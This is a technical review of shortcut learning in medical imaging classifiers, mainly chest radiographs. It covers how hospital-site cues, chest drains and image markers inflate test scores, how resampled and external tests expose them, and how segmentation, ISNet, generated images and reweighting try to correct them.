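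A network could tell the two filters apart with AUCs of 0.98, 0.85 and 0.73 in the three versions. A perfect link between filter and diagnosis clearly lowered the test score in the first two. Hospitals are most like the first version, because networks can identify them almost without error.

Jabbour and colleagues then used their skewed data to test a correction. They trained a network to detect pneumonia, using labels without the skew, before retraining only its last layer to detect heart failure. On data skewed by age, this raised the AUC from 0.66 to 0.84 for test patients from the same hospital.

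The method would be harder to apply to site shortcuts, because it needs a related diagnosis that is about equally common at every site. The rate of fluid around the lungs was 46.1% at Mount Sinai and 11.9% at the NIH, and the rate of an enlarged heart was 33.7% and 2.5%. The method lost most of its benefit when the artificial shortcut was strongly linked to the first diagnosis and easy or moderately easy to detect.

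### Repeating the draw at several strengths

Another way to deal with the changing patients is to draw each training set many times and average the results. Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) did this for tissue slides in *Do Center Biases Propagate?* An earlier study, *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025), had traced errors in classifying cancer type to images of other types from the same medical centre. Carretero and colleagues wanted to know how much such errors grow when the centre predicts the diagnosis.

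The researchers took slides from two centres for each of four classification tasks and kept the size of the training set fixed. They measured the link between centre and diagnosis with Cramér's V, which is 0 when the two are unrelated and 1 when each determines the other. They used five values of V from 0 to 1, drew ten training sets for each value, and tested every classifier on slides without the link. Each classifier used features from one of six foundation models.

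Accuracy fell as V rose for nearly all the classifiers, and most lost a great deal at the highest values. But on one breast cancer task, classifiers built on two models, CONCH and KEEP, held up well. Both models had learned from text as well as images, and their features contained the least information about the centre.

Carretero and colleagues score each classifier by the area under its curve of accuracy against V. This score mixes accuracy with robustness, so the whole curve is worth reporting. For example, a classifier that stays at 0.70 and one that falls steadily from 0.90 to 0.50 both score 0.70. The researchers also tried ComBat, a statistical method that removes each centre's typical shift and spread from the features. It lowered the score in 34 of 48 comparisons.

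Values of V from different datasets are hard to compare. In the most skewed cohort of Zech and colleagues, 99% of the pneumonia cases came from one hospital, but V was only 0.22 because so few patients had pneumonia. The site-only AUC is easier to interpret, although it also depends on prevalence and on the size of each site.

Testing a correction at only one strength of the link between site and diagnosis is not enough. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) tested models on handwritten digits with increasing amounts of noise. The models that did best at one level lost more than 10% of their accuracy at a slightly higher one. Noise is a different kind of change, but a correction could similarly help when the link is weak and fail when it is strong.

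Researchers also have to decide whether the validation data, which they use to choose settings, should contain the link between the shortcut and the disease. *SpurBreast* (Won et al., 2025) splits breast MRI scans so that a recorded feature predicts tumours in the training and validation sets but not in the test set. This reproduces the situation of developers who don't know about the shortcut, but it favours settings that exploit it.

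### Resampling the test set

Once the model is trained, researchers resample only the test patients. They usually compare three sets: one with the same link between site and disease as the training data, one with no link, and one with the link reversed. In the reversed set, the disease is common at the site where it was rare in training. A model that relies on the site then ranks many healthy patients above sick ones, and its AUC can fall below 0.5.

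The reversed test set can expose a shortcut that the original and balanced sets miss. Müller and Berens trained an ordinary network on CheXpert images in which sex and fluid around the lungs matched in 95% of cases. Its AUC was 0.79 on both the original and balanced test sets, but 0.46 on the reversed one. *MIMM-X* (2025) extends the method to two links at once, sex and age.

Researchers can estimate these scores without discarding any patients by using the earlier formula for the pooled AUC as a weighted average of four AUCs. Dropping cases at random within each site and diagnosis changes the weights but, on average, leaves the four AUCs the same. They can therefore calculate the four AUCs on the full test set and change only p and q in the formula.

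For the jointly trained network of Zech and colleagues, three of them are known from earlier (0.805, 0.733 and about 0.99). The one for sick NIH patients against healthy Mount Sinai patients is missing. If the scores follow normal distributions with the same spread in all four groups, then, with Mount Sinai as A and the NIH as B,

Φ⁻¹(AUC(B, A)) = Φ⁻¹(AUC(A, A)) + Φ⁻¹(AUC(B, B)) − Φ⁻¹(AUC(A, B))

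which gives 0.86 + 0.62 − 2.33 = −0.85, or an AUC of about 0.20. The network would usually rank a healthy Mount Sinai patient above a sick NIH patient.

With these four values, the pooled AUC falls from 0.93 in the original test set to about 0.7 with no link (p = q = 0.5) and about 0.3 with the link reversed (p = 0.08, q = 0.20). These are rough estimates, and the last could be off by 0.1. The reversed score also depends heavily on the roughly 270 images of sick NIH patients, so its confidence interval would be wider than the original score's.

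A resampled test needs a comparison model that could not have learned the link, such as one trained at a single site or on balanced data, because the pooled AUC can fall even for such a model. The network trained only at Mount Sinai could not have learned the link, yet by the same calculation its pooled AUC falls from 0.86 to about 0.7 with no link and about 0.6 with the link reversed. The joint network's much steeper fall points to a shortcut.

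### Changing how strongly the model encodes the site

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, changed the model as well as the data. They studied age, which is harder to judge as a shortcut than an arbitrary marker because older people get some diseases more often. They trained a chest radiograph network to predict the patient's age as a second task, and varied the settings so that this training made the shared layers either keep more information about age or lose it.

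They trained 125 models, using five random seeds for each of 25 settings. To measure how strongly each model encoded age, they froze its image layers and trained a simple age predictor on top. They also measured how much each model's error rates changed with the patient's age. If models that encode age more strongly also have more uneven error rates across ages, age is probably acting as a shortcut.

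For fluid around the lungs, the rank correlation between the error in predicting age and the unevenness was −0.22 on the original NIH data, meaning models that encoded more information about age tended to be more uneven. When Brown and colleagues dropped cases until sick patients were on average 11.2 years older than healthy ones, the correlation strengthened to −0.67. On data with matched ages, it was 0.12 and not statistically significant.

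How strongly a model encoded age did not, alone, reliably predict how unevenly it performed across ages. Among models that predicted age about equally well, error rates changed by about 1.6% per decade of life after training on the balanced data and by 47% after training on the skewed data. In a skin disease model, acne was strongly linked to age and the model encoded age well, but changing that encoding had no clear effect on how uneven performance was.

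Brown and colleagues also applied the test to race, but not to hospitals. A version for hospitals would use the accuracy of identifying the hospital instead of the error in predicting age, and could use the AUC at a held-out hospital instead of the measure of unevenness. The result would be easier to interpret in one respect, because a hospital's scanner doesn't cause pneumonia, but the hospital can still indicate how sick its patients are.

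The main difficulty would be making the models vary enough in how strongly they encode site. Brown and colleagues warn that the correlation is unreliable unless the models range from encoding almost nothing about the trait to encoding it strongly. Their ordinary networks predicted age with an error of 11 to 12 years, compared with 6.4 for a network trained only to predict age and 13.6 for always guessing the average, so the encoding could be made stronger or weaker. But site is so easy to identify that most settings might leave it almost perfectly recognisable, and a setting strong enough to remove it might also remove signs of disease. Researchers should check the range before they trust the correlation. Even then, the test only detects a shortcut and doesn't measure how much accuracy depends on it.

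### What resampling cannot test

Researchers can resample by site only if the dataset records it, and a dataset may name the hospital but not the ward or the scanner. Jabbour and colleagues say that balancing prevalence is unlikely to work across many institutions or where data are scarce. With 20 hospitals, some would have too few sick patients to reach the target prevalence.

Other variables change with the site. Mount Sinai's patients were on average 16 years older than the NIH's. If sick and healthy patients at each hospital were about the same age, the sick patients in the cohort with 99% of its pneumonia at Mount Sinai were about eight years older than the healthy ones. That is not far below the gap Brown and colleagues created to produce a strong age shortcut. Zech and colleagues' networks may therefore have used age as well as the hospital's markers and scanners. Matching patients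 on age and severity before resampling would help separate these explanations, but it would discard even more cases.

Resampling is impossible when confounding is complete, as in the early COVID-19 collections. If every patient from a source is sick, then τ = 1 and k = 0, so the rule drops all of that source's patients.

A pass applies only to the link that the researchers varied. A model that ignores the difference between two hospitals may still use the difference between portable and fixed scanners within each. The images also come from the original hospitals, with their image processing and their definition of the disease, so the test doesn't measure how the model handles a scanner it has never encountered. Measuring that requires patients from a new hospital.

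## How to read the result of an external test

A model can score worse at a new hospital without using a shortcut, or score well there while still depending on one.

### When the new hospital is harder

A model's score can fall at a new hospital because the cases there are harder to diagnose, the labels contain more mistakes or the patients differ. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021), a collection of ten datasets for testing models under changed conditions, illustrates the first cause with software that finds wheat heads in photographs. Heads are harder to pick out where wheat grows densely, so even a model trained on dense fields might do badly on them.

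To measure this effect, researchers can train a reference model at the new hospital and test it on new patients there. The drop then splits into two parts:

internal − external = (internal − reference) + (reference − external)

The first part reflects how much harder the new hospital's data are, and the second is the loss from having trained elsewhere. The two single-hospital networks of Zech and colleagues can serve as references for each other:

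| Trained at | Tested at | Drop in AUC | Due to harder data | Due to training elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | NIH | 0.085 | 0.052 | 0.033 |
| NIH | Mount Sinai | 0.055 | −0.052 | 0.107 |

The Mount Sinai network had the larger drop, but mostly because the NIH data were harder. Even the NIH's own network reached only 0.750 on them. The NIH network lost more from having been trained elsewhere, but Mount Sinai's easier data offset half of that loss.

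The split depends on how good the reference model is. The NIH network was trained on few pneumonia images, so a better reference model might score higher, which would move more of the Mount Sinai network's drop into the last column. A reference model can also use shortcuts that work only at its own hospital, which makes the loss from training elsewhere look too large. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues also used such reference models, called oracles.

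### Moving one slide into training

A fair reference model needs about as many labelled images from the new hospital as the original model had from its training hospitals. Koh and colleagues describe a version that needs fewer labelled images, the *mixed-to-test* comparison, which adds some of the new hospital's images to the training data and tests on the rest.

Researchers ran an external test on Camelyon17, using 50 slides of lymph nodes from breast cancer patients, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. They cut the slides into about 450,000 small patches and trained networks to predict whether the centre of a patch contains tumour. Half the patches have tumour at the centre, so guessing gives an accuracy of 50%. Networks trained on three of the hospitals averaged 93.2% on other patches from those hospitals and 70.3% on patches from a separate test hospital.

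The researchers then moved one of the test hospital's ten slides into the training set. On the remaining nine slides, accuracy was 82.9%, compared with 71.0% for the original networks. Each figure is an average over ten training runs, and the difference of 11.9 percentage points is about three times its standard error.

The model lost roughly 12 of the 22 points at the test hospital because it had never seen that hospital's slides. Harder cases could explain the other ten, but Koh and colleagues point out that one slide is very little training data. The internal score of 93.2% is also inflated, because those patches came from the same slides as the training patches.

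This comparison shows that the change of hospital caused much of the drop, but it doesn't show that the networks used a shortcut. Koh and colleagues used equal numbers of tumour and normal patches from each hospital, so recognising the hospital could not help a network predict tumour. Unfamiliar staining is a more likely cause. The networks could still have used differences between slides from the same hospital as a shortcut, since some slides contain more tumour than others.

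An internal score can also be too low. Another WILDS dataset contains microscope images of cells from 51 laboratory batches. Networks were right on 35.9% of internal images and 29.9% of images from new batches. Accuracy on the new batches was 39.8% when the training data included some of their images. The internal test contained more of a difficult cell type, so the 6-point gap between internal and new batches understated the loss from moving to new batches, which was about 10 points.

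Neither kind of reference model shows whether the harder data have difficult cases or unreliable labels. Relabelling a sample from both hospitals can check for unreliable labels, and comparing similar patients can check for difficult cases. CheXNet's AUC for *pneumothorax*, or collapsed lung, was originally as high as 0.889. Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, found that detectors trained only on public data without outlines of the disease reached at most 0.778 at a Munich hospital. All the Munich images showed patients lying on their backs, many of them critically ill, and the researchers think this probably explains the drop. Testing CheXNet on similar patients from its training hospital would show how much of the drop remains when the patients are comparable.

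### Shortcuts that also work at new hospitals

DeGrave and colleagues tested whether networks could recognise a patient's sex and an X-ray's projection (front to back or back to front through the chest) at new sites. Both are possible shortcuts for detecting COVID-19. The networks recognised each with an AUC of at least 0.949 in every internal and external test. If COVID-19 were more common in men at both the old and the new hospitals, a network could gain accuracy at both by recognising men.

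A cue helps at a new site only if it is linked to the disease in the same direction there. Image counts published by DeGrave and colleagues suggest that projection, the direction in which the X-ray beam passes through the body, would not have helped in their external tests. In the Spanish data, 58% of the images from the COVID-19 source were front-to-back, compared with 5% of the negatives. In the other dataset, 26% of the images from the COVID-19 source were front-to-back, compared with 40% of the negatives, so the cue would have misled a network that learned it from one dataset and was tested on the other.

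Patient positioning differed in the same way in both datasets, so it could account for some of the external AUC of 0.70 to 0.76. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that genuine signs of disease account for only a minority of their networks' performance. That is plausible, because the networks lost about half of their performance at the new sites and positioning may explain some of the rest. The researchers did not measure how much positioning contributed.

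### Chest drains

Pneumothorax detectors provide stronger evidence. A pneumothorax is air in the space between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors often treat it with a drain, a tube that shows up on radiographs. As Seah (2021) explains, pneumothorax and drains are therefore strongly linked in many training collections, and networks can learn to look for the tube. Hospitals everywhere use drains, so the shortcut keeps working at new ones. It fails for patients with an untreated pneumothorax, who need the detector most.

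Among their 3,062 Munich radiographs, Rueckel and colleagues found a drain in 74.9% of the images with a pneumothorax on one side and 12.7% of the images without a pneumothorax. By the earlier formula for ranking by site alone, a program that looked only for drains would have an AUC of (0.749 + 0.873)/2 = 0.81, which is higher than the best older detector's 0.778.

The researchers also split the results of two of their own detectors by whether the patient had a chest drain. Algorithm 1 learned only from public images. Algorithm 2 learned from fewer images, but experts had outlined or checked the outline of every pneumothorax in its training data. The table gives AUCs for separating each group's images from all the images without a pneumothorax.

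| Patients with a pneumothorax on one side | Algorithm 1 | Algorithm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.726 | 0.877 |
| With a drain | 0.767 | 0.892 |
| Without a drain | 0.601 | 0.831 |

When every healthy patient in the comparison had a drain and no sick patient did, Algorithm 1 did no better than guessing. Algorithm 2 depended much less on drains. The outlines may not be the only reason, because its training images also came from more hospitals. About 3% of those images came from the Munich hospital, so Algorithm 2's test there was not strictly external.

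The overall AUC is an average of the two subgroup AUCs, weighted by the shares of sick patients with and without drains. For Algorithm 1, 0.749 × 0.767 + 0.251 × 0.601 = 0.725, which matches the reported AUC apart from rounding. A hospital that tested the detector mostly on patients already treated with drains would get an AUC near 0.77, and might then use it in an emergency department where the AUC would be closer to 0.60.

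Newer models have the same weakness. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (2025) reports that most of the models it tested did well on small pneumothoraces when the image showed a drain. When researchers trained only a simple classifier on each model's features, no model did better than guessing on small pneumothoraces without a drain.

Most datasets don't record drains, but researchers can label them. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) uses manual drain labels for 3,709 NIH images with a pneumothorax. In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026), a drain detector trained on these labels found every drain in its test images and had an accuracy of 97.1%. The researchers then used it to label images from other hospitals. It could be less accurate there, so a sample from each hospital needs checking by hand.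 *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* uses similar automatic labels to test whether calibration corrects the drain shortcut.

### Why the generalization gap is a poor target

A correction can close the performance gap between the training hospitals and new sites just by making the model worse at the training hospitals. For example, a model that guesses at random has no gap because it does equally badly everywhere.

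Of Zech and colleagues' three main networks, the jointly trained one had the largest gap in Indiana (0.116) but also the highest AUC (0.815). The network trained on the balanced cohort had a gap of only 0.007 but an AUC of 0.732. Choosing the network with the smallest gap would have meant an AUC 0.083 lower, although that difference is uncertain with only 39 positive images. The balanced network also had far less training data, so this comparison doesn't show that balancing is harmful.

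The gap also depends on which internal score the researchers use. The joint network had no gap when measured against its within-site AUCs instead of its pooled AUC, because it did slightly better in Indiana than at either training hospital.

A large gap between a model's internal and external scores is a sign that the internal score is too optimistic, but only comparing the corrected and uncorrected models on external data shows whether the correction helped.

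### Four outcomes of a correction

The table assumes that both changes are larger than chance would explain.

| Internal score | External score | Gap | Likely explanation | Most useful extra check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down | Up | Narrows | The correction removed a shortcut that fails at the new hospital | More hospitals |
| Up | Up | Either | The model detects the disease better, but may still use the shortcut | Resampled test |
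| Down | Down | Either | The correction removed signs of disease, or a shortcut that also works at the new hospital | Direct edit of the cue, or results split by the cue |
| Up | Down | Widens | The model relies more on features specific to the training hospitals | Within-site AUC |

A lower internal score with a higher external one is the best evidence that a correction worked as intended, but one external hospital is not enough to establish this. On Camelyon17, the uncorrected networks averaged 84.9% at the hospital used for choosing settings and 70.3% at the test hospital, which the researchers picked because its slides looked the most different.

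Results also vary between training runs. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found that internal and external accuracy rose together on many collections of ordinary images, but Camelyon17 was an exception. Models with 95% internal accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% at the test hospital. In the *WILDS* experiments, accuracy at that hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 points between runs that differed only in the random seed. With that much variation and ten independent runs of each model, a correction would have to add about 8 points for researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

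If the internal and external scores both rise, the new model is probably more useful, but it may also rely more on the shortcut. Adding NIH images to the Mount Sinai training data raised the AUC from 0.862 to 0.931 on pooled test images from the two hospitals, and from 0.756 to 0.815 on images from Indiana. The AUC within each of the two hospitals rose by less than 0.02, so most of the pooled gain came from telling the hospitals apart. A resampled test would show how much the model depends on the shortcut.

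When both scores fall, the correction may have failed, or it may have removed a shortcut that works at every site. Suppose a correction stopped Algorithm 1 from using drains, and its AUC became 0.68 both for patients with drains and for those without. Its overall AUC in Munich would fall from 0.73 to 0.68, but its AUC for patients without drains would rise from 0.60 to 0.68. Reporting results separately for the two groups would show this improvement.

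If nobody has recorded the suspected cue, researchers can edit it directly in the images, as DeGrave and colleagues did with text markers. Here they would edit many test images and run both the corrected and the uncorrected model on them. If the corrected model reacts to the cue as strongly as the uncorrected one, the correction did not remove the shortcut, and the lower scores are probably due to lost information about the disease.

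If a correction raises the internal score but lowers the external one, that counts against it. The AUC within each training hospital shows whether the internal gain came from comparing patients at different hospitals. If that AUC also rose, the model may have learned something local, such as one hospital's labelling habits or the differences between its wards.

### When the ranking holds but the threshold fails

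A site shortcut can cause harm that the external AUC doesn't measure. Suppose a network adds a fixed amount to the score of any image that looks like it came from Mount Sinai, and all the images from a new hospital do. Every patient's score rises equally, so the AUC stays the same, but more healthy patients cross the threshold for a positive result. A correction that removed the added amount would prevent these false positives without changing the AUC.

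Thresholds can also fail without any shortcut. If only the prevalence changes between hospitals, Bayes' rule gives the correct probability at the new one:

new odds = predicted odds × (odds of disease at the new hospital / odds of disease at the training hospital)

The odds of a pneumonia label were 0.52 at Mount Sinai and 0.012 at the NIH. A well-calibrated prediction of 50% at Mount Sinai should therefore become about 2% at the NIH, and a prediction of 90% should become about 17%. The two hospitals also differed in their labelling rules and patients, which this adjustment doesn't correct for.

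If a disease is rare at the new hospital, few of the images a model flags may show it, even after the threshold is reset for that hospital. With thresholds set to catch at least 95% of cases in each test set, 27.9% of the images that the joint network flagged in the internal test had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.3% in Indiana.

Researchers should first compare the corrected and uncorrected models at their original thresholds, then recalibrate both on the same small labelled sample from the new hospital and test them again on other patients. If the corrected model's advantage disappears after recalibration, a hospital that can label such a sample may not need the correction.

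## Removing markers, borders and background from the image

If a model recognises the hospital from a letter in the corner of a radiograph, the obvious correction is to remove the letter. Developers can edit the images before training, or train the network on unedited images to ignore everything outside the lungs. Both approaches require knowing where in the image the disease can appear, but not which site the image came from. They can therefore still be used when confounding by site is complete, whereas training a network to ignore the source cannot.

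### Cropping and text removal

Software for removing markers and borders first trims black borders and padding from the image. It then finds text, arrows and metal tokens, and either covers them with a black box or fills the area with pixels estimated from the surroundings (*inpainting*). A box hides the marker but shows where it was, so if hospitals place their markers differently, a model can still use the box's position to identify the hospital.

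The AutoQC tool from *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* crops and inpaints images to remove annotations. It removed every annotation from 88.5% of test radiographs, and another 8.9% had none to remove. In 0.47% it wrongly painted over part of the lungs because of jewellery or metal on clothing.

The AutoQC team tested how removing text affects a classifier only on the task of identifying projection, the direction of the X-ray beam. A network trained on the original images became significantly less accurate when the team removed the text from the test images, so it had been relying on the text. Networks trained on images without text did well whether or not the test images contained it. But the experiment doesn't show whether removing text improves diagnosis at a new hospital, because a label such as "AP" gives the projection directly, while no label gives a diagnosis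 such as pneumonia.

### Cutting out the lungs

A more thorough correction removes everything except the lungs. Teixeira, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, did this in four steps:

1. A segmentation network called a U-Net marks each pixel as lung or background.
2. Software deletes small stray spots and slightly widens the outline.
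3. It blacks out the background, crops the image to the lungs and rescales it to 300 × 300 pixels.
4. An ordinary classifier trains on the result.

In one study, researchers used 2,678 radiographs from eight sources, labelled as COVID-19, other lung opacity or normal, and trained three standard networks on full images and on segmented ones. On new patients from the same sources, the best F1 score for COVID-19 fell from 0.94 with full images to 0.83 with segmented ones. For other opacities it fell from 0.91 to 0.89, and for normal images it stayed at 0.92. Heatmaps showed that the networks trained on full images often relied on the upper corners, where text usually sits. The scores could therefore have fallen because segmentation removed a shortcut, but it may also have removed signs of disease.

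The researchers then trained the same networks to identify the source of each image. The best F1 score, averaged over the two largest sources, fell from 0.93 with full images to 0.78 with segmented ones. For the largest source, a collection from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) pneumonia-detection contest, it fell only from 0.98 to 0.91. That collection supplied 92% of the images without COVID-19 and none with it, so a network that recognised RSNA images could still rule out COVID-19 in most patients who didn't have it.

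In their last experiment, Teixeira and colleagues trained on COVID-19 images from Cohen's repository and tested on COVID-19 images from two other collections, then did the reverse. The average F1 score was 0.74 and the best AUC was 0.90. They concluded that the networks were recognising COVID-19 rather than the source. However, most of the negative images in both training and testing came from the RSNA collection. By the formula for ranking by site alone, a program that recognised only RSNA images would have an AUC of 0.99 in one direction and 0.93 in the other, so an AUC of 0.90 is no evidence that the networks had learned the disease. The researchers ran this experiment only on segmented images, so we can't tell whether segmentation helped.

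Bassi and Attux (2022), in *Covid-19 detection using chest X-rays*, trained one DenseNet-201 on full images and another on images whose background a U-Net had removed, then tested both on images from other sources. The external AUC was 0.906 with full images and 0.917 with the background removed. Accuracy rose from 71.7% (95% interval 64.6% to 78.6%) to 76.1% (69.5% to 82.6%), but the intervals overlap by about two-thirds.

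The test set had only 150 images, 50 each for COVID-19, pneumonia and normal. By the Hanley-McNeil formula, an AUC of about 0.91 with 50 positives and 100 negatives has a standard error of about 0.03, so a difference of 0.011 could easily be chance. All the COVID-19 images came from one hospital in Hannover and all the others from CheXpert, so the test set was itself confounded. Bassi and Attux also used other images from Hannover and CheXpert to choose which version of each network to keep, so the test was not strictly external.

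### Penalising attention outside the lungs

Two years later, *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias* (Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli, 2024) introduced ISNet, which takes the whole radiograph as input but is trained to ignore the background. The method depends on layer-wise relevance propagation, a way of tracing a network's score back to the image. It starts with the score for a disease and works backwards through the layers, dividing the score among the neurons that contributed to it, until every pixel has a share, called its relevance.

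For each training image, ISNet calculates the relevance of every pixel and uses a lung mask to find the relevance outside the lungs. Training reduces this outside relevance along with the ordinary classification error. The trained network doesn't need a mask, so it runs as fast as an uncorrected one.

Bassi and colleagues first tested ISNet with a planted shortcut, adding a triangle, circle or square to the background of each training image depending on the diagnosis. On COVID-19 data, an ordinary DenseNet-121 had an F1 score of 0.775 when the test images contained the matching shapes, 0.434 when they had no shapes, and 0.195 when the shapes pointed to the wrong diagnosis. ISNet scored 0.775 in all three tests. A classifier trained on cut-out lungs was also unaffected by the shapes but scored only about 0.62.

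They then trained on data without planted shapes and tested on images from other sources. For tuberculosis, the external AUC was 0.576 for the ordinary network, 0.667 for a model shown only the lungs and 0.809 for ISNet. For telling COVID-19, other pneumonia and normal images apart, the same three models had average AUCs of 0.808, 0.833 and 0.952.

The tuberculosis result is the strongest evidence for any correction of this kind. In training, all the tuberculosis images came from one collection and all the healthy ones from CheXpert, so diagnosis and source were completely confounded. The ordinary network's F1 score fell from above 0.985 on internal images to 0.566 on external ones, while ISNet's fell from 0.974 to 0.738. This is the pattern expected when a correction removes a shortcut. However, the external images came from a single database, and the published intervals don't cover chance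 differences between training runs.

The COVID-19 result is harder to interpret. The external test included 370 normal images and 1,295 with pneumonia. Bassi and Attux had used exactly the same numbers for training in 2022, taking the normal images from two small tuberculosis collections and the pneumonia images from ChestX-ray14. The normal, pneumonia and COVID-19 images in the newer test therefore probably came from different sources too, and differences between those sources could have raised or lowered any of the scores. Isolating the lungs also didn't improve detection of COVID-19 itself, for which the AUC went from 0.860 to 0.846. The average rose only because the network got better at recognising normal images.

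It is not obvious why ISNet did so much better than cutting out the lungs, since neither method relied on the planted shapes. Cutting out the lungs may have done worse because it adds an artificial edge, which varies with the segmentation software's mistakes.

The choice of heatmap also seems to matter. Bassi and colleagues tested two older methods that use other heatmaps to penalise attention to the background. GAIN uses a coarse map from the network's last image layer, while Right for the Right Reasons measures how sensitive the score is to each pixel. For COVID-19, GAIN had an external AUC of 0.724 and Right for the Right Reasons had 0.775, both below the ordinary network's 0.808. For tuberculosis, both did better than the ordinary network, with 0.676 and 0.728 respectively.

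### Attention guidance without an external test

Two methods published in 2026 also guide attention with class activation maps, which are coarse maps from the last image layer. In *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification*, Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues (2026) train a second network to distinguish these maps from real lung masks. The classifier learns both to diagnose the image and to produce maps that the second network classifies as real masks. With DenseNet-121, the share of attention outside the lungs fell from 32.5% to 27.0%, and the F1 score rose from 0.898 to 0.926.

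The same team's second method, in *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* (2026), replaces the second network with a simple penalty:

penalty = max(0, attention outside the lungs − attention inside the lungs)

The penalty applies only when more than half the attention lies outside the lungs. By the team's own measure, ordinary training already put about 90% of DenseNet-121's attention inside the lungs, so the penalty probably affected few images. The method also blurs the lungs, shuffles them in tiles and halves their brightness, and discourages the network from relying much more on one of the properties altered by these changes than on the others. The F1 score rose from 0.899 to 0.931.

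Neither method has been tested on external data. The team trained and tested both on the COVID-19 Radiography Database, a public collection that combines images from several sources. A higher internal score on such data doesn't show that a model has stopped using a shortcut. The researchers also enlarged the smaller classes with altered copies of images before splitting the data, so copies of the same radiograph could have ended up in both the training and test sets. They report that the models' attention sometimes became too narrow and missed parts of the lung that mattered for the diagnosis.

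### Adding disease to radiographs

Generated images can also break a misleading link. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that adds a finding to a radiograph from a written instruction, such as "right upper lobe mass", while mostly preserving the rest of the image. Radiologists checked 800 edited images and judged about 93% of them realistic.

RoentMod edits signs of disease, not hospital markers. It targets shortcuts in which a model uses one disease as a clue to another. When Cooke and colleagues added a lung mass to normal radiographs, the scores from a recent model called Ark+ rose for all six findings they tested, by 20 to 58 percentile points. Some of that rise may be justified, because the edits often changed more than intended. For most findings other than an enlarged heart, radiologists still saw an enlarged heart in 35% to 50% of the edited images.

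To correct the shortcut, the researchers generated 10,000 normal radiographs and made edited versions of each, with one requested finding per image. They trained a DenseNet-121 on 136,000 of these artificial images and 65,315 real ones from the NIH. If an image might contain a finding they hadn't requested, they labeled that finding with the rate at which radiologists had seen it in similar images.

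They compared this network with a public model trained only on NIH images. The table gives AUCs on two collections that were not used to train the networks or the image generator. CheXpert has no hernia labels.

| Finding | CheXpert, NIH-only model | CheXpert, with RoentMod | PadChest, NIH-only model | PadChest, with RoentMod |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.525 | 0.549 | 0.664 | 0.675 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.734 | 0.798 | 0.890 | 0.907 |
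| Fluid in the lungs | 0.702 | 0.762 | 0.762 | 0.796 |
| Fluid around the lungs | 0.822 | 0.851 | 0.832 | 0.847 |
| Mass | 0.565 | 0.578 | 0.841 | 0.833 |
| Hernia | – | – | 0.784 | 0.898 |

Nearly all the scores rose, but the comparison can't show that removing the shortcut was the reason. The public model used different training settings and a different split of the NIH data. The image generator was trained on MIMIC-CXR, so the artificial images also added information from a second hospital. A fairer comparison would include a third network trained on the same number of generated images without the one-finding-at-a-time design. The correction also introduced a new shortcut. Because each artificial image had only one requested finding, the retrained network tended to underestimate a disease when another was present.

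### Why site cues survive

Blacking out the background does not change the contrast, sharpness or image compression in the lung region. In COVIDx, sharpness or contrast alone separated positive from negative images fairly well, and Dack and Dai's networks still identified the source of an image almost perfectly from the heart and lungs. Penalising attention outside the lungs has the same limit, because a network can avoid the penalty while recognising the scanner from lung texture.

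The outline of the lungs also carries information, because it reflects the patient's build, position and depth of breath. Dack and Dai could usually tell which collection an image came from using the outline alone. Teixeira and colleagues rescaled every pair of lungs to the same size, which removes some of this information but not the shape.

Segmentation can even add a clue to where an image came from. The masks that Teixeira and colleagues used to train their U-Net did not all follow the same rules. For images from Cohen's repository, the masks included the area where the lung overlaps the heart, and the U-Net often left it out. The U-Net's masks and the reference masks disagreed on 4.1% of their combined area for those images and on under 2% for three older collections. If a U-Net draws the lungs differently for each source, a classifier can learn the source from the shape of the cut-out.

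Disease can also change the mask. Pneumonia and fluid turn parts of the lung white, making them look more like the surrounding tissue, so a segmentation network may cut away the diseased area. Bassi and Attux deliberately left the lung behind the heart out of their masks, so their classifier could not detect pneumonia there. Masks that remove diseased lung are especially harmful at a new hospital with sicker patients, so researchers should check masks separately for each site and diagnosis.

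Penalties based on class activation maps can also miss a shortcut, because each cell of the map draws on the area around it. A cell inside the lung can respond to a marker just outside it, and the map will then look correct even though the model still uses the marker.

### Changes in external scores

The changes below are in AUC, compared with an uncorrected model.

| Method | Compared with an uncorrected model at a new site? | Change in external AUC |
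|---|---|---|
| Cropping and text removal (AutoQC) | No, not for any disease | Unknown |
| Lung segmentation (Teixeira and colleagues) | No | Unknown |
| Lung segmentation (Bassi and Attux) | Yes, but the same sources helped select the model | +0.011 |
| Lung segmentation (Bassi and colleagues) | Yes | COVID-19 task +0.025, tuberculosis +0.091 |
| ISNet | Yes | COVID-19 task +0.144, tuberculosis +0.233 |
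| Class activation map guidance (Batchuluun and colleagues) | No | Unknown |
| RoentMod, for pneumonia | Yes, but against a separately developed model | CheXpert +0.024, PadChest +0.011 |

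## Rebalancing data and removing site information during training

Developers can weaken the link between site and diagnosis in the training data, the network or its outputs, rather than editing the images. Most of these corrections require a record of where each training image came from, but not lung masks. Much of the evidence comes from stand-ins for the hospital, such as patient sex or an artificial pattern, because researchers can control these more easily.

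### Weighting rare combinations of site and diagnosis

Instead of dropping cases until a disease is equally common at every site, developers can make the rare combinations of site and diagnosis count for more. If p(a, y) is the share of training images that come from site a and have diagnosis y, each of these images gets the weight

w(a, y) = p(a) · p(y) / p(a, y)

The numerator is the share this combination of site and diagnosis would have if the two were unrelated. In *oversampling*, developers draw images at random, with repeats, in proportion to their weights. In *reweighting*, they use each image once per pass and multiply its error by its weight.

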